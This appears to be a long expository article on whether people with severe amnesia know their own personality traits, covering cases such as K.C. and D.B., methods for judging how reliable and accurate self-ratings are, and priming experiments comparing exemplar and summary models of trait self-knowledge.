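# Knowing one's personality without remembering one's past: trait self-knowledge in amnesia

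## Kinds of memory, and what amnesia removes

Trait self-knowledge is what people know about their own lasting dispositions, such as being stubborn, kind or slow to anger. Amnesia casts doubt on whether this knowledge rests on memories of one's own past, even though a woman who thinks herself stubborn can usually recall an argument she refused to drop. K.C., a man from Toronto, suffered a severe head injury in a motorcycle accident in 1981 and afterwards could not recall a single event from his life. *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self* (Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides, 2002) describes how the psychologist Endel Tulving gave him a list of adjectives and asked which of them described him. K.C. gave much the same answers on two occasions, and his mother, who rated him on the same list, agreed with most of them, so he seemed to know his own traits without remembering his past.

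### Remembering an event and knowing a fact

In 1972 Tulving proposed separating two kinds of memory. Episodic memory holds particular events that a person has lived through, each with its time and place. Semantic memory holds facts and concepts, with no record of when or how the person learned them. Nearly every adult knows that August has thirty-one days, for example, but hardly anyone could say when they learned it. In an example from the reference publisher Salem Press, remembering the cereal one ate this morning is episodic, while knowing that cereal is a common breakfast food is semantic.

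The definitions have changed since then, as Renoult and Rugg show in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*. In 1972, Tulving tied semantic memory closely to language, as a "mental thesaurus" of words and their meanings, and did not strongly claim that semantic and episodic memory were separate systems. By 1983, he had widened semantic memory to knowledge of the world in general and had come to think that each system could operate without the other. His account of episodic memory also came to center on experience. In *Episodic Memory*, Tulving (2002) says that a person who remembers an event mentally travels back to it and relives it as part of her own past. He called this state autonoetic, or self-knowing, awareness, and distinguished it from the "noetic" awareness that comes with merely knowing something.

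The later version works better for events that a person knows about but no longer remembers. A man may remember his own wedding, including the heat in the hall and his brother losing a page of the speech. Or he may know only that he married in Leeds in June 1994, much as he knows that his grandparents married in 1931. He can give the date and place correctly in both cases, but he remembers the day only in the first. In the second, he has personal semantic memory, which is factual knowledge about himself that he holds without recalling an event.

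K.C. knew his whole life in this second way, and his knowledge had gaps. Tulving, Schacter and colleagues (1988), in *Priming of Semantic Autobiographical Knowledge*, report that he knew his brother had drowned and that he himself had driven a truck for an engineering company. He could not recall the circumstances of the death or a single trip in the truck. When they asked him for the saddest moment of his life, he answered that it was when his brother died. They took this to be an inference from the fact of the death, not a memory of the moment. He had been an avid reader, but he could not name the most interesting book he had ever read, because he had no stored fact from which to infer an answer.

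A correct answer about the past is poor evidence that someone remembers it. The problem is worse in healthy people, because their episodic and semantic memory mix all the time. Tulving held from the beginning that the two interact. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* surveys recent accounts that go further, in which interacting brain networks may support both.

Investigators therefore use a stricter test, which goes back to Francis Galton in 1879. The tester reads out a common word and asks for a specific event it brings to mind, and the event's date. Klein and colleagues used 24 words, including *surprised*, *car* and *sing*, and allowed two minutes for each. If someone responded to *lonely* by saying they generally felt lonely among strangers, the tester pressed for a particular time and place. Two judges counted a response as episodic if it met at least two of three conditions: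 a specific time, a specific place, and the person's own involvement. Two healthy people in their seventies produced a full memory for every word. The patient, D.B., a 78-year-old man whose heart had stopped during a game of basketball, produced none. He gave answers to six of the words, which his family judged to be scrambled fragments of his distant past.

A score of zero on this test shows that a patient cannot consciously recall events, but traces of them might remain and could in principle influence his judgements without his noticing. Klein and Gangi give two replies in *The multiplicity of self*. The first is that episodic memory means conscious recollection by definition, though this doesn't settle whether such traces exist. The second is that in experiments, people judged themselves with no sign that memories of particular acts had become active.

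### What goes and what stays

Amnesia is a profound loss of memory that takes two forms. Retrograde amnesia is the loss of memories from before the injury or illness, and anterograde amnesia is the failure to form lasting new ones afterwards. A woman with both might be unable to recall her last job or this morning's visitor. According to Allen (2018), in *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia*, most patients have some of each, and the damage most often lies in the medial temporal lobe, the inner part of the temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus.

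Retrograde loss usually has a gradient, with patients losing memories of the years just before the injury and keeping older memories better. In the 1950s, surgeons treating the epilepsy of H.M., the most famous amnesic patient, removed tissue from both his medial temporal lobes, but he could still recount events from his remote past. If a patient like H.M. calls himself kind, he might be relying on a memory of something he did as a boy. We can rule this out only in a patient whose episodic loss covers his whole life, and such patients are rare. In 1988 Tulving and colleagues could find no other published case as complete as K.C.'s.

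Amnesia leaves many other abilities intact. K.C. had an IQ of 94, close to the average of 100, and understood language normally. Short-term memory also survives. It is usually measured by digit span, the number of digits a person can repeat back at once. D.B. managed six, and the two healthy people averaged 6.5. K.C. could keep a long question in mind for about a minute if nothing distracted him, which was enough for a hand of bridge. Amnesic patients also keep their old skills and can learn new ones. K.C. could play the organ, and he could explain how to change a flat tyre even though he didn't remember ever changing one.

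Less obviously, amnesia can also impair the ability to imagine events. When Tulving and colleagues asked K.C. what he would be doing that afternoon, or next summer, he could not describe it, and he called his mind "blank", the same word he used for his past. Allen reports that many patients with hippocampal damage have trouble imagining a coherent scene, though some do as well as healthy people. An amnesic patient may therefore have few imagined episodes as well as few remembered ones, so we can't simply assume that he judges his character by picturing how he would behave.

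Amnesia affects old and new factual knowledge differently. Patients often retain facts they learned before the injury. K.C., for example, kept most of his school mathematics, history and geography. Researchers have long disputed whether amnesic patients can learn new facts. Duff, Covington and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, argue that semantic memory needs the hippocampus just as episodic memory does. They cite an experiment in which H.M. tried to learn eight rare words, such as *quotidian* and *manumit*. Healthy people needed about seven trials on average. H.M. had still learned none of the words after twenty trials, when the experimenters ended each session. In another experiment, amnesic patients studied forty three-word sentences and could complete 19 per cent of them by the end, compared with more than 75 per cent for healthy people.

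Tulving has evidence for the opposing view. K.C. learned a substantial part of a set of 64 three-word sentences over many widely spaced sessions and retained them for months, though he could not recall any visit to the laboratory. Tulving also describes three young people who lost hippocampal tissue very early in life. They cannot reliably recall what has happened to them, but they made normal or nearly normal progress at school. The memory researchers Larry Squire and Stuart Zola suspect that a small remnant of episodic memory makes the learning possible in such cases. Neither side disputes that adults with severe amnesia learn new facts slowly and badly, if at all. A patient might therefore keep old knowledge of their own character after the injury but have difficulty learning about any later change in it.

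### Causes, and how much knowledge each destroys

Four of the many causes of amnesia account for most of the patients whose trait knowledge psychologists have discussed. These causes differ in the harm they do to semantic memory.

Some of the clearest cases involve head injuries. K.C. had widespread lesions, and *Memory as Social Glue*, a study of amnesic patients' close relationships, reports that he lost nearly all of the hippocampus on both sides. He still had fairly good knowledge of facts from before the accident, but with gaps. He recognised the house where he had lived until he was nine but not the college he had attended for three years in his twenties. A milder blow can cause temporary amnesia. After a concussion, W.J., an 18-year-old student, could not remember most of the preceding six or seven months, but had intact semantic memory throughout and recovered completely within about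 a month.

Loss of oxygen, for instance when the heart stops, has more varied effects. The three young people whom Tulving describes lost their hippocampal tissue in this way and have nearly normal general knowledge, but D.B.'s is impaired. Klein and colleagues asked him 36 questions about the facts of his life, such as the names of friends, his addresses and his occupations. He answered 42 per cent correctly, against 92 per cent for the healthy pair. He could give a detailed account of the American Civil War but believed that British explorers had discovered the Americas around 1812.

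Encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, can leave a pattern of memory loss much like K.C.'s despite different damage. In amnesic patients, the herpes simplex virus is often the cause. One such patient, R.S., showed no sign of working episodic memory but learned a considerable amount about people and news events after his illness. Another, S.S., could answer questions about his own past without recollecting any of it.

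Alzheimer's disease differs from these. It is a dementia, which worsens over years and impairs much more than memory, and it has no single day of onset that separates life before the disease from life with it. Klein and Gangi describe K.R., a woman in the late stage. She did not know the date or where she was, had trouble finding words and naming objects, and sometimes believed that her dead husband was alive. Her estimates of how long she had lived in her care home ranged from two months to fourteen years.

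D.B. and the three young people show how much patients can differ even when their amnesia has the same cause. The cause is therefore only a rough guide to what a patient still knows, which can be established only by testing that patient's factual memory.

### Traits, and how a patient rates them

A personality trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way across many situations, so no single event settles whether a person has it. Someone can be irritated one morning without being an irritable person, and a generous man may still refuse to lend his car. Traits also show in behaviour, so a wife or daughter can judge them too, and researchers can compare her judgement with the patient's own.

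To find out what a patient believes about his traits, researchers ask him to rate how well a list of adjectives describes him. Klein and colleagues chose 60 adjectives of about average familiarity and meaningfulness from published norms, ranging from flattering to unflattering words such as *prejudiced*, *sad* and *ungrateful*. D.B. rated how well each word described him as "not at all", "somewhat", "quite a bit" or "definitely", and rated the same words again a week later. His daughter also rated how well each word described him, so the researchers could compare his two sets of answers with each other and with hers.

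The instructions can also specify a period. W.J. had to describe what she had been like during her first term at college, which she could not remember. A relative can rate the patient as he is now or as he was before he fell ill. If the patient's personality has changed, the correct ratings for the two periods differ, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing which period each person was describing.

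The task requires little of the kind of memory that amnesia destroys. The patient must know what each adjective means, attend to one printed word at a time and pick one of four answers, all of which K.C. and D.B. could do. He doesn't have to recall a date, a place or an event. A person with advanced Alzheimer's disease might not manage the task, since someone who has lost the meaning of *prejudiced* could give it an odd rating even if she knows her own character well. The patient also doesn't have to explain his choices, so the sheet records that he circled "quite a bit" beside *stubborn* but not how he arrived at that answer.

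## How a self-rating is judged reliable or accurate

To measure the reliability of a patient's self-ratings, researchers have him rate himself again on the same traits, perhaps a week later, and check how closely the two sets of ratings agree. To measure accuracy, they compare his ratings with an outside criterion, usually ratings of him on the same traits by a relative or caregiver, called an informant.

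### Repeatable and wrong

In this invented example, a man rates himself on six traits from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("definitely"), and his daughter rates him too.

| Trait | Man, week 1 | Man, week 2 | Daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Generous | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Talkative | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tidy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stubborn | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Irritable | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A man with amnesia might rate his personality twice and give identical answers, but call himself calm and generous when his daughter sees him as irritable and stubborn. If she is right, his ratings are reliable but inaccurate. He could give the same answers each time by repeating an opinion he formed thirty years ago, or just by choosing flattering words.

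*Neural substrates of socioemotional self-awareness in neurodegenerative disease* reports that people with two dementias affecting the frontal and temporal lobes misjudged how much concern they now felt for others. On average, their ratings came within a quarter of a point of their relatives' ratings of them as they had been before the illness. The researchers concluded that the patients were giving a real opinion rather than answering at random. However, the spread around that average was wide, about six points either way, and the average is weaker evidence of reliability than a second round of ratings would be. K.R., the woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease, did rate herself more than once, and her answers were repeatable but out of date.

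Unreliable ratings can be accurate only by luck, so a retest is still worth doing. A known weakness of retests is that healthy people may remember their earlier answers and copy them. *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100* (Henry, Thielmann and colleagues, 2022) recommends a gap of about two weeks, which is long enough to make copying unlikely but too short for much real change. Amnesia largely removes the problem. D.B. could not tell which items had been on a list he had just studied, so he was unlikely to remember what he had circled a week earlier.

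### Correlations and percentages

Klein and colleagues measured both reliability and accuracy with a correlation, a number that runs from −1 (opposite patterns) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same pattern). To calculate it across traits, one converts every rating to a standard score, *z*, which is its distance from that rater's own average in standard deviations. One then multiplies the two raters' standard scores for each trait and averages the products over all *K* traits:

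*r* = (1/*K*) × Σ (*z* of self-rating × *z* of informant's rating)

A trait raises the total when both raters put it on the same side of their own averages, and lowers it when they put it on opposite sides. The invented man's ratings correlate 1.00 with his own a week later and −.76 with his daughter's. The formula ignores overall level, so if a daughter marked every adjective one step higher than her father did, their ratings would still correlate perfectly.

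Most personality research instead takes one trait, such as talkativeness, and correlates hundreds of people's self-ratings with their informants' ratings. Allik, Borkenau and colleagues (2015), in *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?*, call this trait agreement. They call the correlation across traits for a single pair of self-rater and informant profile agreement. The two are equal on average if the ratings are first standardized so that every trait and every person has the same mean and spread. Raw profile correlations tend to be higher, so a single patient's raw profile correlation is best compared with other raw profile correlations rather than with trait correlations.

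The correlation is also imprecise. Even if we treat 60 adjectives as unrelated traits drawn at random, a correlation of .60 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .41 to .74. The real uncertainty is larger because related adjectives, such as *kind* and *generous*, carry overlapping information.

Tulving reported K.C.'s results as percentages, such as 73 per cent agreement with his mother. Percentages are easy to understand but overstate how well the raters agree, because two people who answer at random will still agree on some items. The usual correction for this chance agreement is a statistic called kappa, which Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025) explain in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*.

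Suppose a patient and his sister each go through 40 adjectives and answer yes or no. Each says yes to 24 of them, or 60 per cent, and they give the same answer on 30, or 75 per cent. Now suppose they had answered at random but kept to 60 per cent yes. Both would say yes to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of the adjectives, and both would say no to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent. They would agree on 52 per cent while knowing nothing about him. Kappa is the gain over chance, divided by the largest gain possible:

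κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle and colleagues suggest thinking about disagreement instead, which many people find more intuitive. The patient and his sister disagree on 25 per cent of the adjectives, about half the 48 per cent expected by chance. When both raters say yes equally often, as they do here, kappa equals the ordinary correlation between their yes-or-no answers.

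The correction for chance depends heavily on how often people say yes. If the patient and his sister had each endorsed 80 per cent of the adjectives, chance agreement would be 68 per cent, and the same 75 per cent would give a kappa of only 0.22. K.C.'s 73 per cent could therefore mean that he and his mother agreed fairly closely or rather little, depending on how many adjectives each of them endorsed.

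### How much agreement noise allows

Even two people with the same view of a patient won't match perfectly, because ratings contain noise. Someone misreads a word, or wavers between "somewhat" and "quite a bit". We can think of each rating as a settled opinion plus noise, and of reliability as the share of the variation in a person's ratings that comes from the settled opinion. One rater's noise has nothing to do with the other's, so it spreads the ratings out without making them agree any better. The result is:

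observed *r* = *r* between the settled opinions × √(reliability of self-ratings × reliability of informant's ratings)

The correlation between the two raters' settled opinions cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an old textbook on hiring tests, recommends judging a correlation against this ceiling rather than 1.00. If a patient's reliability is .70 and his daughter's is .80, the ceiling is √.56, or about .75. An observed correlation of .60 is then 80 per cent of the maximum, so the estimated correlation between their settled opinions is .80.

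Noise explains only part of the disagreement between healthy people and their informants. Henry and colleagues gave 416 adults a questionnaire twice, about 13 days apart. Its 100 items measure six broad traits, each divided into narrower ones. The median retest correlation was .88 for the broad traits and .81 for the narrower ones. In a separate student sample, the median correlation between self-ratings and informants' ratings of the same traits was .54 for the broad traits and .43 for the narrower ones. If informants are about as reliable as the people they rate, noise would still allow a correlation of up to .88 for the broad traits, far above .54.

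Single items are noisier, with a median retest correlation of .65, which matters because each adjective on a patient's list is a single item. In *Nuanced HEXACO*, Henry, Baker and colleagues (2024) pooled data on 5,978 people and found a median self-informant correlation of .30 per item, which rose to .46 after they adjusted for unreliability. Unreliability therefore leaves much of the disagreement between self-ratings and informant ratings unexplained.

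Retest correlations for whole profiles are the fairest comparison for a single patient. In the 2022 study, the median participant's two sets of answers to all 100 items correlated at .66, so D.B.'s correlation of .69 over one week is ordinary for a healthy person.

### Agreement without self-knowledge

Close agreement between a patient and his daughter doesn't necessarily show that he knows himself, because both might prefer flattering words. He might circle "definitely" beside *honest* because he would like to be honest, and she might do the same because she loves him. Kappa doesn't correct for this shared preference, because it adjusts for how many adjectives each rater endorses, not which ones.

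They might also both be describing a typical person. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* explains that this inflates accuracy because most people resemble the average, so a rater who describes the average will be right about most people. An amnesic patient who had lost all knowledge of his own character but still knew what people are generally like could rate himself accurately on many traits this way.

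Klein and colleagues tested for this by comparing D.B.'s self-ratings with ratings of the two healthy control participants, each made by the participant's own son or daughter on the same 60 adjectives. These children were not describing D.B., but they too knew which words are flattering and what older people are usually like. If that shared knowledge explained his agreement with his daughter, his self-ratings should have matched the children's ratings about as well as they matched hers. Instead, his self-ratings correlated more than twice as strongly with his daughter's ratings as with those of the other children.

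The comparison also shows that shared assumptions explain part of the agreement, because D.B.'s ratings correlated .30 on average with those of the strangers' children. That baseline comes from only two families, so it would be too high if one of the control parents resembled D.B. and too low if both were unusual.

With a larger sample, researchers can remove the average profile directly by subtracting the mean rating for each trait from each person's rating. If people rate themselves 3.4 for *kind* on average, a man who gives himself 3 has a score of −0.4, meaning that he rates his kindness below the average self-rating. Agreement on these differences is called distinctive agreement. *Who Did I Swipe On?*, a study of online dating, uses a current version of the method and treats the average profile as reflecting both what is typical and what is flattering. Subtracting the profile therefore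 deals with much of both problems, but it doesn't show how much of the lost agreement came from each.

Removing the average profile can greatly reduce agreement between self-ratings and informants' ratings. Allik and colleagues compared the self-ratings of 4,115 people in four European samples with ratings by informants who knew them well. Mean profile agreement was .57 before they removed the average profile and .41 afterwards. In *The impostor phenomenon in the eye of knowledgeable others*, agreement with mothers fell from .47 to .29, and agreement with friends from .41 to .23. In the European samples, however, between 15 and 22 per cent of pairs agreed better after this correction.

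A raw correlation of about .60 is therefore less impressive than it first appears, for patients and healthy people alike. A case study with two controls has no dependable average profile to subtract, so the strangers' children serve as a rough substitute.

### What an informant can get wrong

All of these calculations use the informant's ratings as the standard, and the informant may be mistaken. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* assumes that there is a truth about a person's traits, but that researchers need several criteria to approximate it. These include agreement between self and other, agreement among other people, and success in predicting behaviour. Studies of amnesic patients have mostly relied on ratings from one relative.

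A close relative is a sensible choice of informant. *An other perspective on personality*, which combines results on 44,178 people, found that informants became much more accurate only when they were close to the person, and that frequent contact improved accuracy less. Closeness helped most with traits that are hard to see, such as emotional stability, and very little with traits that people strongly judge as good or bad, such as agreeableness.

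Agreement in healthy people follows a similar pattern. *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence* describes earlier work in which raters agreed better on traits that are easy to observe and carry less praise or blame. In *The Prospective Predictive Power of Parent-Reported Personality Traits and Facets*, parents' and adolescents' ratings of the adolescent correlated .63 on extraversion and .38 on agreeableness. A mother can hear how much her daughter talks at dinner but not the unkind remarks her daughter holds back, and she sees little of her daughter at school. Some disagreement therefore comes from raters having different evidence and doesn't show that either was careless.

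Informants also project their own character onto the people they rate. In *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character*, people rated their acquaintances as about as moral as themselves, but their ratings were still reasonably accurate after the researchers accounted for this. Ashton and Lee (2025), in *Self- and Observer Reports of Personality*, report some of the same projection between close acquaintances for honesty and openness to experience.

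Agreement described as "moderate" can vary widely. In *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, Zola, Condon and Revelle (2021) found correlations of .63 to .72 between self-ratings and informant ratings on four of five broad traits, all except openness. Participation was voluntary, which may have favoured people whose informants knew them well. Either way, an amnesic patient and his wife should not be expected to agree about his personality more closely than healthy people and their spouses do.

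The informant's job is harder when the patient's personality has changed. Researchers seldom have ratings from before an illness, so they usually ask a spouse or child to describe the patient both as he is now and as he used to be. Chiriboga, Jang and colleagues (2014), in *Recalled attributes of parents with Alzheimer's disease*, warn that present circumstances can influence such recollections. A daughter worn out by caring for her father may remember him as more difficult than he was, or she may idealise his past self, which would exaggerate the change.

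Adult children rated a parent on twelve pairs of adjectives, such as *kind–cruel*, and did so again ten months later. Their ratings of the parent before the disease correlated .62 on average between the two interviews, and their ratings of the parent at the time of each interview correlated .50. The children clearly had a lasting impression of what their parent had been like. These correlations measure reliability but don't establish accuracy, because a family can hold a mistaken impression for years, just as the man in the table can.

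People's recall of their own childhoods provides some evidence that memories of past dispositions can be inaccurate. *ADHD and Neurodegenerative Disease Risk* cites a study of 22-year-olds in which nearly 40 per cent of those who remembered no childhood symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder had in fact had the disorder. Relatives may be more or less accurate, since they observed the person from outside.

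Informants also do not always describe the period they are asked about. Tolea and Galvin (2020), in *Relationship Between Patient and Informant Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Status*, note that informants asked about a patient's lifelong traits often describe the patient before the disease, while the patient may describe himself as he is now. In *Carers' interpretation of the recall period and perspective-taking*, carers asked to rate how a person with dementia had been over the past seven days still drew on that person's personality before the diagnosis.

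Some questionnaire items can make memory loss look like a change in personality, even when everyone has the right period in mind. *The associations between personality traits and quality of life* gives the example of a conscientiousness item about forgetting to put things back in their proper place. A man with dementia may leave the milk in the cupboard because his memory is failing, and his wife's honest answer would be scored as a drop in his conscientiousness.

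A second informant reduces some of these errors. In the impostor study, combining the mother's and friend's ratings raised overall agreement with the self-ratings to .53 and distinctive agreement to .33. A second informant would help less with recollections of the patient's former personality if both informants had learned the same family stories about him.

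## Reaction-time experiments on how people judge their own traits

Starting in the late 1980s, the psychologists Stanley Klein and Judith Loftus timed healthy people's responses to questions about themselves to try to find out which of two ways they judge their own traits. A woman who calls herself stubborn might recall particular occasions, such as an argument she refused to drop, and conclude from them that she is stubborn. Or she might already hold the opinion that she is stubborn and look it up in memory.

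An exemplar is a memory of one occasion on which a person showed, or failed to show, a trait. According to the exemplar model, also known as the computational model, people judge their own traits by retrieving exemplars and working out how well the trait describes them. According to the summary model, or abstraction model, people have already worked this out and stored the result as a trait summary, such as "usually kind". When asked about the trait, they retrieve the summary without needing the exemplars. In both models, self-knowledge comes from past behaviour, but the models differ on when the person draws the conclusion. If the exemplar model is right, a man who has lost all his exemplars should be unable to judge his own traits.

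### The priming experiments

The experiments rely on priming, in which one task speeds up the next because both need the same information. Someone who has just remembered helping a neighbour move house will be quick to produce that memory again. Klein and Loftus used three tasks:

- Describe: decide whether the word *kind* describes you.
- Recall: remember a specific incident in which you behaved kindly.
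- Define: think of the meaning of *kind*.

On each trial a person does two tasks in a row on the same word, pressing a key after each, and a computer times the second. The most important trials end with the recall task. If a woman judged herself kind by retrieving an occasion when she was kind, she should now recall one faster than she would after merely defining the word. If she consulted a summary of her traits instead, the judgement should not speed up her recall. Under the exemplar model, recalling a kind act should also speed up a judgement that follows it.

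The method doesn't require people to be aware of what they retrieve. Klein (2013), in *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge*, points out that an exemplar activated unconsciously should still be easier to recall a moment later. Priming could therefore reveal traces of memory that a test of conscious recall, such as Galton's, would miss.

Klein reports that in over a dozen studies, priming occurred only when the summary model predicted it. Judging whether a trait described them helped people recall an incident no more than defining the trait did. This was true even for traits that described them only moderately or poorly, for which some theorists had expected people to lack summaries.

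Two other psychologists, Brown and Keenan, objected to the define task. Keenan suggested that someone defining *kind* might think of looking after a neighbour's cat. If defining a word and judging a trait both call up memories of one's own behaviour, they would speed up recall equally, and comparing them would not reveal the effect of judging. In *The functional independence of trait and behavioral self-knowledge*, Klein, Babey and Sherman (1997) therefore had 19 students read the word silently instead of defining it. Judging a trait still did not speed up recall of an incident more than reading the word did, and recalling an incident did not reliably speed up a later judgement.

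In *Priming Exceptions*, Klein, Cosmides and colleagues (2001) removed the first task on some trials. Students took 6.4 seconds to recall an incident whether they had just judged the same trait or had done nothing beforehand. If judging and defining had both primed recall, students should have been slower with no first task.

### When people do consult particular memories

Finding no priming means little unless the method can detect priming when it occurs. Under the summary model, priming should occur when people have little experience to judge from. They need to see a fair amount of behaviour before they can generalise from it, so until then they should have to rely on exemplars.

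In a second experiment, Klein, Babey and Sherman asked 16 students who had been at college for about two months to judge whether traits described them since they arrived or before they left home. The students judged themselves at college 0.7 to 0.8 seconds faster after recalling an incident than after reading the trait word. For their lives at home, the difference was only 0.14 seconds and could easily have been chance. The researchers note, however, that first-year students asked to recall any incident mostly choose one from college. Such memories might not speed up a judgement about life at home even if people base those judgements on memories of particular incidents.

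A study of students' knowledge of their mothers avoids this problem. For traits that described their mothers moderately well, students recalled a matching incident 2.3 seconds faster after judging the trait than after defining it. Klein and colleagues found no such priming for traits that students considered highly typical of their mothers. The researchers proposed that students had seen their mothers' most typical traits often enough to form summaries of them, but had not seen the other traits often enough.

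How well a trait describes someone's mother is only an indirect measure of experience. Sherman and Klein (1994), in *Development and Representation of Personality Impressions*, controlled experience directly by having students read about an invented man called Bob. The students read about either two or eight moderately kind things he had done, such as letting another car into traffic, and the same number of moderately intelligent things. They then either judged Bob on one of the two traits or defined that trait, and recalled something he had done that matched it. Afterwards they wrote down what they had recalled so that the researchers could check it.

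Students who had read about two acts took 4.5 seconds to recall one after judging Bob, compared with 6.2 seconds after defining the trait. Among those who had read about eight, the times were almost equal, at 4.3 and 4.4 seconds. The first group had apparently judged Bob from particular acts and the second from a summary. Sherman and Klein caution that the first group might have had a tentative summary they didn't trust, or have retrieved the acts to support an opinion they already held.

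The same experiment casts doubt on a claim about how much time summaries save. Klein, Cosmides and colleagues (2004), citing earlier work by Klein and Loftus, write in *On the Acquisition of Knowledge About Personality Traits* that using a summary saves five to six seconds per answer. Students judging Bob took an average of 4.1 seconds after reading about two acts and 3.4 seconds after reading about eight, a difference that could have been due to chance. So a quick answer is weak evidence that someone used a summary.

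Sherman (1996), in *Development and Mental Representation of Stereotypes*, found that people learning about unfamiliar groups move from exemplars to summaries, as they do when judging individuals. For the self, however, Klein, Sherman and Loftus (1996) corrected Klein and Loftus's account in *The role of episodic and semantic memory in the development of trait self-knowledge*. They found that people have semantic knowledge of their traits even where they have little relevant experience, and can base their judgements on it. This matters for W.J., the student with temporary amnesia, because she had to rate herself during her first term at college.

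### When summaries form

A person could build a trait summary by looking back over stored episodes, or could start forming it while watching the behaviour. Which process people use matters for anyone with amnesia, because only the second could work without lasting memories of the events.

Sherman and Klein tested this with a second version of Bob, whose acts were more striking, such as visiting a sick friend in hospital or scoring 100 per cent on a calculus quiz. Students read about either one or six acts for each trait. This time, judging Bob did not speed up recall in either group, which the researchers took to mean that a single striking act had been enough for students to form a summary.

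The students judged Bob faster when they had read more about him, taking 2.2 seconds after six acts and 3.8 after one. Defining the trait did not become reliably faster. Since the students did not seem to be retrieving the acts when they judged him, Sherman and Klein concluded that the extra acts had their effect earlier, as the students read them. In their account, people work out what each act implies about a trait as they learn of it, and keep adjusting their summary of the person afterwards.

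The experiment supports the first part of this account better than the second. All the relevant acts were kind or intelligent, so a faster judgement shows that the students' opinion of Bob had become easier to retrieve, but not that they would have revised it if he had started behaving unkindly. The results also concern people with normal memory, and Klein accepts that unconscious memories of events might still help to form summaries.

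### Summaries and their exceptions

A trait summary describes how someone usually behaves, so it can mislead in a particular case. If a friend is usually calm but loses his temper about money, it helps to remember those outbursts before asking him for a loan. In *Decisions and the Evolution of Memory*, Klein, Cosmides and colleagues (2002) argue that memory evolved to supply useful information for decisions. They therefore proposed the scope hypothesis, which says that retrieving a generalisation should also bring up episodes inconsistent with it, to show its limits.

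The 2001 experiments tested this by sometimes using opposite traits in the two tasks. A student might judge whether she was polite and then have to recall a time she was rude. Eighteen students answered about themselves and another 18 about their mothers, using 96 adjectives. The table gives their average time to recall an incident, in seconds.

| Trait judged or defined first | Incident recalled | After defining | After judging |
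|---|---|---|---|
| Own traits | Same trait | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Own traits | Opposite trait | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| Mother's most typical traits | Same trait | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Mother's most typical traits | Opposite trait | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Mother's moderately typical traits | Same trait | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| Mother's moderately typical traits | Opposite trait | 7.3 | 8.2 |

After judging their own traits, students were about 1.5 seconds quicker to recall an incident that contradicted the trait, but no quicker to recall one that matched it. They showed the same pattern for their mothers' most typical traits. The pattern reversed for their mothers' moderately typical traits. This fits the hypothesis, because the students probably had no generalisation about those traits for contradictory incidents to limit.

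The hypothesis fits less well for traits that people think they lack. A student who considers herself rarely rude was about 1.2 seconds quicker to recall being *polite* after judging whether she was rude, but being polite is not an exception to being rarely rude. The researchers answer that the question was about rudeness, so the useful memories are of situations in which she was not rude, however often she is rude. That is reasonable, but it changes the meaning of an exception to a memory that conflicts with the trait in the question, even if it agrees with the person's opinion of herself.

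These results also limit what the earlier experiments can show, because judging oneself does seem to activate episodic memories, though not the ones an exemplar model would most obviously require. If the scope hypothesis is right, a patient without episodic memory could still report that he is usually calm but could not recall the times when he wasn't.

### Could the experiments have missed something?

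Keenan objected more generally that people might retrieve matching exemplars without the test detecting it. The self-judgement experiments usually had fewer than twenty students per group. When priming did appear in the studies described here, it made responses 0.7 to 2.3 seconds faster. The experiments would probably have detected an effect near the top of that range but could have missed a much smaller one.

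Keenan also explained why priming might disappear as experience grows, even if people always use exemplars. Activation might spread across all the relevant memories (a fan effect), so that two memories each receive enough to speed up recall but eight each receive too little. Sherman and Klein's second experiment counts against this explanation, because a single striking act should have received plenty of activation and yet showed no priming. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because students recalled striking acts faster overall than moderate ones, which left less room for priming to speed up recall.

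The experiments with opposite traits provide further evidence against the fan effect. A polite person has many memories of being polite and few of being rude. According to the fan effect, only the rude memories would have enough activation to come back quickly, so she should be quicker to recall being rude whether she has just judged if she is polite or if she is rude. The students were quicker to recall being rude after judging whether they were polite, but quicker to recall being polite after judging whether they were rude.

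Klein, Babey and Sherman also looked for evidence that didn't depend on an absence of priming. They timed 12 students who judged traits and recalled incidents on separate trials. The researchers argued that if both tasks relied on a single memory system, anything that slowed one should slow the other. Recall was slowest for traits that described the students poorly, whereas judgements were slowest for traits that described them moderately well. The researchers concluded that the tasks use different memory systems, though they admitted that the result cannot identify which ones. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that a moderately fitting trait is hard to judge. Someone who is sometimes tidy will hesitate over whether *tidy* describes her, wherever she gets the information.

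The most direct challenge came from *Semantic self-knowledge and episodic self-knowledge* (Sakaki, 2007), which did find priming. In three experiments, people recalled personal episodes faster after accessing knowledge of a similar trait than after comparison tasks such as accessing an irrelevant trait, reading a meaningless word, thinking about their mother or using general knowledge. Sakaki concluded that trait knowledge and personal episodes are associated in memory rather than independent.

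In *The functional independence of trait self-knowledge*, Klein, Robertson and colleagues (2008) replied that Sakaki had misinterpreted their position and left out much of the evidence against her view. They also objected that she had used procedures they had warned against because the results can be interpreted in more than one way.

Part of this disagreement is about what "independent" means. *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom, 1996) defines it as semantic memory being able to function without episodic memory. The two could still be linked, since a summary might supply the answer first and then activate related episodes. Sakaki's results therefore don't show that people need episodes to judge themselves, but they do weaken the argument from missing priming, which relied on matching episodes staying inactive during those judgements.

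### Why healthy people cannot settle the question

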